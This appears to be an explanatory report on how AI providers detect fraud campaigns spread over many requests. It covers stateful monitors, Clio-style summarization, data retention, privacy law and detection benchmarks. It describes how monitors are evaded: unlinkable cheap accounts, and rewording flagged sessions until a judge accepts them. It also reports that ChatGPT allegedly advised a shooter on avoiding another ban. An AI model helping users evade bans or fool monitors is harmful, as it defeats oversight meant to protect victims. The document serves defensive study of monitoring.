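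In the original test, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful plans, none of which were in its training data. It wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a test on one version of each plan, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so an attacker would usually have received one or two answers by then. TwinGate reduced a live automated attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%, and the rate stayed below 20% when the attacker tried to evade it.

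These results don't contradict the proof, because the harmless requests were much easier to recognise. They came from general collections of instructions for chatbots and weren't matched to the attacks. In one example from the paper, someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money asks several questions about how electrical faults start fires. An apprentice electrician might ask the same questions, but the test included no matched requests. A monitor could therefore do well by learning which subjects tend to appear in harmful plans.

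In the later test, every TwinGate setting that met both limits blocked nothing. Settings that met only the 1% limit on matched requests blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary traffic. The researchers at first gave TwinGate less than 5% of each request. After they corrected this, it could partly recognise requests for attack pieces, with an AUC of 0.78, but its scores were so close together that no threshold was usable. TwinGate may have failed partly because the long programming requests were very different from the short questions in its training data.

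After these results, Sun and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims success for a stateful monitor explain how it groups requests and why that grouping should match the people who share the answers. They also want evaluations to include matched requests and to report what happens after a block. TwinGate's original evaluation would have met only some of these recommendations.

### How much of this applies to real campaigns

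The proof doesn't show how often real attackers use accounts that a provider can't link. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies used to collect training material from Claude. Anthropic linked accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in one company's case, shared payment methods. Bans had limited effect because the services that resold access replaced banned accounts with new ones.

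Even a much more careful operator can leave traces. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used a separate ChatGPT account for each conversation. OpenAI detected the activity and banned the accounts, although requests for help with malware are much more revealing than a request for a login page. Both cases were also solved by a provider, so they don't show how common the worst case is.

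Sun and colleagues say their data can't answer that question either. They invented the tasks, generated the matched requests and chose how to group the honest users. The 17.54% and 0.80% figures show how much the downside of defence can vary, but neither is an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

The theorem fits phishing kits reasonably well and romance scams poorly, because it treats harm as something the attacker assembles. A monitor can stop a phishing kit by denying its least popular piece, but no single piece of a courtship is essential to the operator. Defending against a romance scam could therefore mean blocking many more requests than the theorem suggests. If each message helps the operator a little, and the monitor can't tell his messages from honest ones, then halving his help means blocking half of all matched requests, and stopping it means blocking all of them. Sun and colleagues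 don't make this calculation, but it follows from their assumption that the log contains no hint.

Linking accounts wouldn't show whether the operator is honest, either. If he made all five requests from one account, they could be identical whether he was an engineer who loved the widow or had invented the engineer to rob her. In Sun and colleagues' model, a monitor with information about who shares the answers makes no mistakes. Here, that information would show that one man made all five requests, but not whether he was lying.

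Scale helps the defender, however. A worker in a scam compound may send hundreds of messages a day to many different people under one persona. An honest user's history is unlikely to match all of that, so the theorem's assumption is much less plausible for a busy scam operation than for three requests about a website.

### Ways out

The proof covers only monitors whose evidence comes from the request log. Sun and colleagues name several measures that would add other evidence, make repeated attempts harder, or limit what someone can do with an answer. The last column of the table below is this report's assessment, since the researchers didn't study scams.

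| Measure | What it changes | Likely value against romance scams |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable linkage, for example through identity or payment checks | The provider learns which accounts belong together | Could connect workers in one compound, but wouldn't show whether a persona is real |
| Costly new identities and rate limits | Each new account or further attempt takes money or time | Useful mainly against operations that need many accounts |
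| Reputation | Familiar users keep full service while new ones face more checks | Some, at the expense of new customers |
| Trusted outcomes | The provider learns what happened after it gave the answer | High, if victims or messaging services report the scam |
| Limits on use, such as restricted tools and sandboxes | The answer works only in an approved setting | Low for text that anyone can copy, higher for agents that send messages themselves |

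A new identity can be very cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what sellers charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo identification rules are stricter. These are averages for online platforms in general, not prices for ChatGPT or Claude.

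At the American price, five accounts cost $1.30, which wouldn't deter anyone who hopes to take thousands of dollars from a victim. Even at the Japanese price, they cost less than $25. The difference matters more to a large network, because 20,000 accounts would cost about $5,000 in the United States and nearly $100,000 in Japan.

Identity documents provide a stronger link. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that uses an official ID and a selfie, which an outside company, Persona, collects and holds. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the policy applies from July 2026 to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. That is a better response to an uncertain flag than an immediate ban. But the check can only confirm that a real person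 holds the account, so a captive worker in a scam compound could pass it.

Reports of outcomes fit romance scams best, because they can supply the fact missing from the log. The WhatsApp lead that started the Poipet investigation was this kind of evidence. A bank that notices a customer sending her savings to a fake trading site could also provide it, though perhaps only after the first payment. For this to work, banks, messaging services and AI companies would have to share information, including some about honest users' private conversations.

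## Looking for patterns without reading every chat: Clio and the privacy of users

Without a tip from a bank or messaging service, a provider has to look for campaigns in its own records, which are mostly honest people's private conversations. In *Clio* (December 2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe a system that Anthropic built to show what people use Claude for without anyone reading the chats. They compare it to Google Trends, which reports what people search for but not who searched.

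### From a chat to a label

Clio processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a few set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. The operator's request on day 16 might become "the user asked for a kind reply to someone who feels low".
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a position on a map of meanings, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the positions into k clusters. It assigns each position to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
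3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
5. A further check scores each description for privacy and removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

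Clio then groups similar clusters into broader categories for analysts to browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so computing power does not limit this kind of monitoring.

### How accurate and how private

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also lowered the quality of the test chats. Both figures measure how well Clio sorts chats by broad subject, which is not enough to detect a campaign.

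People also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long chats on several topics, where the summaries left out some requests. They usually kept the more harmful ones, which is useful for investigating fraud.

To test privacy, the researchers examined 5,000 real conversations. About 10% contained details that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary and to zero in the final cluster descriptions.

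The judge in this test was also a Claude model, so if Claude fails to recognise some kind of detail as private, that detail could get through the summary, the description and the test. The judge was right on 98% of 1,237 examples built to be difficult, which makes a large gap of this kind less likely.

### Taking the privacy barriers away

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and the results can be traced to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see them.

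Tamkin and colleagues describe three networks that Anthropic found this way. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In the second, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. The third was a group of accounts reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed the suspicious clusters before banning anyone, and Anthropic said it took no automatic action based on a cluster.

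The research version of Clio protects people by discarding information an investigator needs. Its minimum cluster size hides small scam compounds as well as small family businesses. Leaving out names protects the widow, but it also removes the invented engineer's name, which an investigator could have searched for. The researchers list this loss of detail among Clio's basic limits.

All three networks were also large and repetitive. Tamkin and colleagues keep the number of clusters secret because it would indicate how much coordinated activity could occur without forming its own cluster. One man courting one widow is surely too little activity to form one. Clio also can't reliably establish what a user intends, and it can't show that a kind of misuse is absent.

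Clio exposed gaps in Anthropic's other filters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged people who wanted advice on their CVs. The missed translations are worrying for fraud detection because scam compounds routinely ask for translations, though nobody tested whether the filters also miss translated fraud.

### Summaries of summaries

Two months later, Anthropic described a method much closer to what the operator's case needs. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains how the company watched for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. One model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), covering what the user wanted and what happened. Another model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report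 on the overall pattern.

The report includes a rating of possible harm and cites the interactions that support it. A reviewer reads the report first, then the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This gives the reviewer a better basis for a decision than a score alone, because they can check the model's reasoning against the text.

One example is a click farm, which earns money from fake clicks on advertisements. A single request to click a button could come from a click farm or from someone testing a website, and only the whole pattern of use distinguishes them. The monitor also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not described that kind of misuse.

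Reviewers rated 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues say they also measured precision and recall for the user-level reports, which matter most for detecting campaigns, but they give no figures, so the accuracy of those reports is unknown. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse they had found was advertising spam on online marketplaces.

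A report of this kind could describe the operator as someone who writes affectionate messages to a bereaved woman abroad and has begun asking about trading deposits. It would be summarizing his love life, as it would for an honest man in a long-distance relationship. Anthropic gives the summaries the same access controls as the original chats, which is sensible because a summary of someone's private life may reveal more than any one message.

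### Clio's second life as a research tool

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and outside researchers have begun to use its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams saw only clusters and counts. When a cluster reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated data to its safety staff as a lead.

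Those leads need to be interpreted carefully. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions slightly favour names that describe harm clearly. A cluster of people writing to partners abroad, for example, could get a title that makes it sound like a scam.

Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify someone from it. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

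In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that this audit's test was too easy. They ran their own copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones, and assumed an attacker could plant conversations in the sample. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the targeted chats, and the answers were almost always right. The success rate fell when the sample was larger.

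Anthropic judged planted conversations impractical because it reveals the sampling dates only after a study, and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that bad actors already send AI services huge numbers of conversations, and Anthropic's own report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts supports this. But their experiment put the planted chats straight into the sample, skipping the step Anthropic considers hardest, so 65% is not an estimate of the risk to a real user.

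They want formal privacy guarantees, meaning a mathematical limit on how much any one chat can change the published result. Such a guarantee suits published statistics, but it would defeat the purpose of an investigation, which is to find the few accounts that make a difference to the result.

### How long the evidence lasts

A provider needs stored text, or a record derived from it, to follow one person over time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out the storage rules for its consumer plans, and OpenAI publishes its storage rules for developers who use its programming interface (API).

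| Kind of use | How long the company may keep it |
|---|---|
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT | Up to 30 days |
| Claude chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude chat that safety systems flag | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 for the safety scores |
| Claude chat that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed |
| Developer's traffic to OpenAI, by default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |

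Each company can keep data longer when the law requires it, and also to deal with misuse.

Which campaigns a monitor can connect depends on how long chats are stored. If the operator deleted each of his five chats as soon as he had his answer, a 30-day limit could still leave all of them on the server on day 20. When Google introduced temporary chats for Gemini in August 2025, it said it would keep them for up to 72 hours. Under that rule, no two of his requests would be stored at the same time, because he made them at least four days apart. A four-month courtship also lasts longer than the 30-day limit, so its early chats would be gone before it ended unless something in the first weeks triggered a flag.

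It is odd that Anthropic can keep scores for seven years but text for only two. A score can stay on file for five years after the conversation that would explain it is deleted. If a filter wrongly flagged someone, neither that person nor a reviewer could check the score during those years.

Payment details and device records can link accounts, which storage alone doesn't do, but families share cards, people in libraries share computers, and free users may never enter a card number. If a provider treats everyone on one device as a single person, a flag on one user will apply to all of them. An identity check avoids some of these errors, but it also ties a legal name to a record of what that person asked an assistant in private. That may be enough to keep a political dissident or someone leaving a violent partner from using the service.

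### Contracts that keep nothing

Some businesses can't accept any of this. A hospital or law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outsider will hold their data. Providers have offered such customers zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no prompts or answers after handling a request.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that "some forms of misuse only become detectable across many requests". The company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and automated systems review them by default.

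Customers objected. In late November the 30-day retention minimum was still the default, but eligible businesses could temporarily use the Fable models without retention until Anthropic finished introducing a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a reversal within three months, but its headline overstates the change.

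OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also states that serious misuse may show up only across several interactions. It describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in which the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but don't see the text.

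This protects an honest hospital well. It works less well when the customer is a company that makes chat software for scam compounds, because that customer is part of the scheme. The customer would hold the logs and receive the detailed alerts, while OpenAI's investigators would have little more than the word "fraud". They couldn't look up the law firm or fiancé mentioned in the messages unless the customer shared those messages.

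OpenAI has two safeguards against that. Customers need its approval for zero retention, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep flagged content and have people read it. It isn't clear whether a romance scam would count as a severe risk.

The hardware behind such systems can enforce privacy protections that would otherwise rest on a company's promise. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a machine that its operator can't look into, and attestation lets an outsider verify which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved problems. If nobody at the company may read a chat, its staff can't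 easily tell a wrongly flagged customer why the error happened.

### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, but not to truly anonymous data. Anthropic therefore uses draft European guidelines to test whether anyone could single out a person in its research clusters, match them to other records, or infer something specific about them. A safety run whose results can be traced back to accounts can't pass this test, so the GDPR applies to it in full.

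Data minimisation is the first obstacle. A company may use only personal data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and may not keep it longer than that purpose requires. The regulation's preamble names preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, but a provider would still have to explain why it needs three months of everyone's chats when one month, or a short summary, might do.

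Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate a person, for instance their behaviour or reliability. A running fraud score is a clear example. The GDPR permits profiling if the company has a legal basis and tells people about it, and people can object. Data about health or someone's sex life has stronger protection, and a monitor for romance scams would process mostly that kind of data.

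The law also protects people who appear in a conversation but never opened an account. When the operator pastes in the widow's messages, the provider gets her data without her knowledge. She would probably benefit most from a monitor that reads those messages, but nobody has asked her whether she wants them read.

Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A single refused request almost certainly doesn't meet that threshold, but a permanent ban on a freelancer who depends on the service might. Where an exception applies because of a contract or consent, the company must still let the person contest the decision and have a human consider it.

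A reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends may not be enough. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that a provider's staff always follow would also be an automated decision. The reviewer needs time and evidence, including some access to the chats.

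### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to tell someone

A provider that finds a dangerous user must also decide whom to tell. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California over the February 2026 mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that the company flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack but failed to warn the police.

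MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) summarises a press investigation that found the shooter had already had an account banned and that ChatGPT later gave advice on avoiding another ban. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Canada's federal government said the findings raised "serious questions".

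The province's account is an allegation. If it is right, the detection worked, but the company failed in what it did next. Banning one account left the person behind it as dangerous as before and able to come back.

Outsiders may struggle to learn what OpenAI knew. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order, The Canadian Press reported in October 2026.

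Providers have the strongest reason to report a conversation when someone's life is at risk and the provider may be the only one who knows. But people also write violent fiction and confide dark thoughts they will never act on, and some would stop confiding if a chat could lead to a police visit. A rule that limits reports to specific, credible threats, after a person has read the conversation, respects both concerns, though it will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes lead to a report on someone harmless.

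Fraud calls for a different answer because scammers are rare, so most of the people a monitor flags are likely to be honest, and no police force could use such a list. A scam also develops slowly enough for milder measures. Once an investigator has confirmed it, a warning to the messaging service or the victim's bank could protect the victim's savings sooner than a criminal complaint across two borders. The person typing may also be a captive, and a report to the wrong police force could put them in danger.

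### The argument between privacy and safety

Safety teams can point out that keeping a chat private does little to protect the widow if the chat is being used to rob her. Separate, quickly deleted conversations help an operator avoid detection. Automated review is less intrusive than it sounds, since software can scan millions of harmless chats without any person learning what is in them. A provider that keeps no history has to judge each request alone, and may therefore refuse more honest people.

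Privacy advocates reply that the harm begins when the record exists, because thieves can then steal it and courts can demand it. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order stood for several months. With different instructions, a system built to find fraudsters can also find protesters, which is one reason Tamkin and colleagues list threats to civil liberties among Clio's risks.

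Their best argument against monitoring for romance scams in particular is that it would be disproportionate, since providers would review everyone's affectionate messages to catch people who can switch to a model on their own computers. We can't tell from the published evidence whether the loss of privacy is justified, because no provider has reported how many scams it can stop by keeping a longer history. Until one does, the case for keeping ordinary chats longer is weak. There is a better case for looking more closely at accounts already flagged for something specific, such as one persona courting several people.

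### Keeping a number or a token instead

A provider could also remember less. With a short-lived risk score, it deletes the chats and keeps one number for each account, which fades with time. If the score halves every ten days, then after each request

new score = old score × 2^(−d/10) + score of the request

where d is the number of days since the previous request. Take the invented suspicion scores from the example of the three-prompt buffer: 0.05, 0.08, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.30. On day 20 the operator's total is about 0.67, more than any single request earned. An honest user with one request at 0.40 would be down to 0.10 after 20 days.

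A thief who stole these numbers would learn very little, but so would a reviewer, because a score of 0.67 could come from a courtship or from a run of unlucky medical questions. The score is better suited to deciding when to ask a question or start keeping text for a short time than to deciding on a ban. It also fades for scammers who wait, and it can't detect a dialogue that a colleague has already pasted in.

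Anonymous credentials instead let a provider limit each person's use without knowing who they are. They rely on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s. The user proves once that they are a real customer. Their software then creates, say, 100 random numbers for the day and disguises each one. The provider signs the disguised numbers, and the software removes the disguise, which leaves valid signatures on numbers the provider has never seen. Each request uses up one number. The provider can check that the signature is its own and that nobody has used the number before, but it can't tell which customer is asking.

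That would slow a compound worker who chats with a hundred people in a shift, and make him pay for more credentials. It wouldn't stop the operator, who needs five requests in three weeks, and it would help him because the provider could no longer tell that the five came from one person.

A compromise is a credential that produces the same code for all of a person's requests in one month and an unrelated code in the next. The provider could then connect the courtship of the widow with the question about deposits without learning the operator's name. But he could still rent a second person's credential, and if he began the courtship in the last week of a month and asked about deposits in the next, the requests would appear to come from two different people.

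## Measuring detection without blocking honest users: CSTM-Bench and FragBench

Suppose a service has a million accounts, and 100 of them are each used to run a different campaign. A detector with 75% recall will find 75 of the campaigns. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it will also flag about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. If the rate is 0.01%, it will flag about 100 honest users, and about 43% of its flags will be correct.

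Recall is the same in both cases, so a paper that reported only recall would rate the two detectors equally. (Magnet also had 75% recall, but it flagged about 3.6% of harmless cases.) If b is the base rate, meaning the share of accounts that run campaigns, then

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

Researchers choose b when they build a benchmark, and they usually set it far higher than the rate a public chat service is likely to see. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, applies this formula to a monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. Misbehaviour made up 8.1% of its test cases, which gives a precision of 60%. If one account in 10,000 were running a campaign, fewer than one in 500 of the same monitor's flags would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a base rate of 8%. Even at that rate, no model it covers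 caught three quarters of the harmful cases while reaching 70% precision.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real base rate, and a provider would struggle to measure it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when violations are rare, false alarms dominate the count. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags about 1.01% of accounts, a hundred times the true share of campaigns. The provider can subtract the false alarms it expects, but only if it knows their rate very precisely. If the rate drifted unnoticed from 1% to 1.01%, the corrected count would include about 135 campaigns that don't exist.

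Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. A test needs about 30,000 honest accounts with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. The published tests of cross-session detection are much smaller.

### CSTM-Bench: attacks spread over many sessions

Azarafrooz released CSTM-Bench in April 2026. It tests monitors for AI agents with a particular job, such as customer support or managing a company's documents. Each agent has a written policy on what it may and may not do, which clearly defines a violation. Romance scams have no equivalent definition, because no policy forbids writing an affectionate letter.

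The benchmark has 54 scenarios, each with a few dozen sessions at most. In 26 of them, someone spreads an attack over several sessions. In one type of attack, the attacker asks ordinary questions about a company, and the answers together reveal who works for whom, which would help anyone planning to impersonate a manager.

The other 28 scenarios are harmless, and Azarafrooz reports them in two groups. Half contain plain, legitimate work. The other half are deliberately confusing. In some, a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request for approval. In others, two agents each receive half of an instruction, and the halves together look like a secret plan. Reporting the groups separately prevents easy cases from hiding a monitor's mistakes on hard ones.

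Azarafrooz used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in three monitors. The first read each session alone, the second read the full log of all sessions, and the third read the 50 messages ranked most informative in a separate step.

In the original scenarios, the monitor that read each session separately caught every attack, so detecting them didn't require looking across sessions. Azarafrooz therefore made a harder version, in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reworded the sessions this monitor had flagged until the monitor accepted them or six attempts had failed. The rewording had to keep concrete traces such as file names and web addresses. Afterwards, 12 of the 26 attacks contained no session that looked wrong by itself.

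| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | Plain harmless cases flagged | Confusing harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Reading the whole log did not help the judge much, even though every log fit in its context window and the longest filled only 15% of it. Azarafrooz attributes this to harmless sessions diluting the signal. In six of the reworded attacks, the judge recognised a bad session when it read that session alone but not when it read the whole log.

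The monitor that read 50 selected messages did best overall, but its lead was small on the attacks that matter most here, those invisible in any single session. It caught six of these 12 attacks and the full-log monitor caught five, according to Azarafrooz's lists of missed attacks. Most of its lead came from attacks that the simplest monitor also caught. Its lower number of false alarms is a better argument for it, although three mistakes in 14 confusing cases is still a lot.

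The benchmark's headline score combines F1 with a measure of how little the stored messages change between checks, since a stable memory takes less computation to process. The full-log monitor has no such memory and automatically gets full marks for stability. It therefore scores 0.868 on the original attacks, compared with 0.775 for the monitor with selected messages, even though it caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the two scores are not comparable.

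Azarafrooz also warns that every number is only directional. A monitor that wrongly flags 19% of plain harmless cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 14 such cases. CSTM-Bench is meant to reward detection before the attack succeeds, but the full-log and selected-message monitors each gave only one verdict per whole scenario, so the results show little about how quickly they detect attacks.

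### FragBench: real incidents, invented bystanders

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) starts from reports of 24 real incidents. These include the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025, remote workers who got jobs under false identities, and False Witness, the fake law firms that OpenAI investigated. Attackers' use of AI is directly documented in 13 incidents and unconfirmed in six.

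The researchers recreated each campaign as a set of 4 to 16 requests and made 100 variations by changing details such as names and files. When a safety judge refused a request, they had models reword it until the judge accepted it or they ran out of attempts. This raised the acceptance rate from about 60% to almost 100%. The judge saw one request at a time, and the researchers had reworded refused requests to pass that check, so it does about as well as guessing on the finished dataset. This result doesn't show how often such a judge would miss a real campaign.

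Next, an AI agent carried out the requests in a sandbox, and the researchers recorded every tool use. Their detectors treat these events as points in a network and link events that belong to the same session or mention the same file or address. Each event is described by 121 numbers, which encode details such as which tool the agent used, whether it worked, and how much data went in and out. The numbers don't capture the wording of the request. An operator who only asks for translations and letters would generate no tool events, so this kind of detector would have nothing to examine.

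Seven detectors reached F1 scores between 0.878 and 0.956. Mehta and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate, but their results for individual campaigns imply one. In one campaign, nearly all the test events were harmless, so a detector's accuracy was roughly the share of harmless events it didn't flag. Accuracy in that campaign ranged from 84.4% to 94.7%, so the detectors wrongly flagged about 5% to 16% of harmless events.

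That campaign also shows how much F1 depends on the base rate. The best detector scored 0.956 over all the campaigns together but 0.063 on this one, where about 97% of its flags must have been wrong. Its false alarm rate was the same, but there were far fewer attack events to find.

The researchers describe their detectors as user-level, but they calculated these scores per event. The share of honest users with at least one wrongly flagged event is probably higher than the false positive rate for events, and the paper doesn't report it.

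### What else a detector might have learned

The attack logs in FragBench come from real runs in the sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up the harmless logs, imitating their format. A detector could therefore score well by telling real logs from invented ones, without recognising an attack.

Mehta and colleagues caught one such problem themselves in an early version, where each harmless task had a single step and was therefore "almost trivially separable" from the longer attacks. They then matched the lengths and typical amounts of data, but left a full search for remaining differences to future work. This matters because their detectors use features that include amounts of data and numbers of errors.

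The test also doesn't measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar campaigns, which providers need to know. The researchers trained on some variations of each campaign and tested on others, so a detector may be recognising a campaign from its training data with different file names.

Other safety tests have had similar problems. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tried deliberately simple rules on existing benchmarks. In one public sample, the average length of an agent's commands alone separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.910. In another dataset, a rule that looked up the name of each tool reached an F1 of 0.901, but only 0.495 in an area of activity it had not learned from. The simplest rule, which flagged everything, reached an F1 of 0.836 on steps from AgentHarm, the benchmark behind DecomposedHarm's agent tasks, because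 most of the steps were harmful.

These results don't prove that better detectors use the same shortcuts. To check, Demirkiran and Ernstberger replaced an agent's tool names with meaningless ones. The share of steps that Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked rose by 11.5 percentage points, and all the additional blocks were false alarms according to the dataset's labels. GPT-5.6 Luna's results hardly changed. So a cosmetic detail of a test can change one model's measured false-positive rate but not another's.

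In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much familiarity with a dataset can inflate a score. He trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from 18 collections. One classifier's AUC was 0.996 on new examples from the same collections, but fell to 0.912 on collections held out of training. Another classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If a collection contains only attacks, a classifier can label its prompts correctly just by recognising the collection.

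CSTM-Bench is less exposed to this problem because Azarafrooz did not train the judge on its scenarios. But Claude Opus reworded only the attack sessions in the harder version, so a detector trained on that version might learn to recognise Opus's style.

The most useful next experiment for FragBench would be to run harmless tasks in the same sandbox and hold out entire campaigns for testing. FragBench could also report the score of a detector that uses only the size of each log. If that detector came close to the high scores already reported, those scores would be weak evidence that the other detectors recognize attacks.

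### Comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate

Pramod and colleagues retested the sequential monitor as part of a unified benchmark they proposed in October 2026. The benchmark contains about 6,200 conversations in one format and covers split-up attacks and prompt injection. They fix the share of harmless conversations that a monitor may flag and compare how many attacks each monitor catches.

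Unlike an F1 score, the result doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the test. It also suits providers, because a team that can review 500 accounts a month knows roughly how many false alarms it can handle and can set the monitor's threshold using ordinary traffic.

But their 10% limit would allow 100,000 false alarms in the example of a million accounts. The benchmark can't test a limit of 0.01% because it compares the split-up attacks with 583 harmless multi-step tasks, and a single false alarm among those is a rate of about 0.2%.

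Pramod and colleagues also measure whether a flag comes at the right time. They define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one of their examples, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen financial information to the attacker at message 68. Only a first flag between messages 25 and 68 earns credit.

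Three monitors each caught 93% to 96% of split-up attacks, but they raised their first flag inside the window in only 17%, 43% and 50% of cases. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, though some would be on time for a chat assistant that drafts messages for a scammer to send.

The benchmark includes 1,644 conversations in which the agent eventually refuses. When it refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because the agent did nothing harmful. That is reasonable if a flag interrupts the conversation, but if it leads an investigator to look at the account, a refused request is still useful evidence. Test designers therefore have to specify what a flag leads to before they count it as a mistake.

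### What a test for social engineering would need

None of these benchmarks can show how well a provider detects romance scams. CSTM-Bench and the unified benchmark cover agents with tools, and FragBench includes some fraud but records it as tool use. A useful test would start with honest people whose requests resemble a scammer's.

| Honest user | What a detector might mistake for a scam | What could show the difference |
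|---|---|---|
| Translator | Love letters for many unrelated people | Different senders, with no shared persona |
| Novelist | An invented suitor who manipulates a widow | Chapters and revisions, with no replies from a real person |
| Dating-app user | Affectionate messages to several strangers | A consistent identity and no turn towards money |
| Fraud researcher or trainer | Requests for realistic scam messages | Questions about recognising and preventing the scam |
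| Victim checking a suspicious chat | The scammer's own words | A question about whether the other person is genuine |

A scammer could imitate the hints in the last column, so the test should include scammers who pretend to be novelists or translators. It should also include honest users who explain themselves badly, such as someone writing in a second language who gives a vague answer about their work. Without these hard-to-distinguish cases, a test can make a detector look much better than it is, as the test of ten policies showed.

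Researchers should report the results separately for each group and language, so that anyone deciding whether to use a detector can see whether it wrongly flags some groups more often. Suppose a hypothetical detector wrongly flags 100 people among a million, and 50 of them belong to a group of 1,000 professional translators. The overall false-positive rate is 0.01%, but the rate for translators is 5%.

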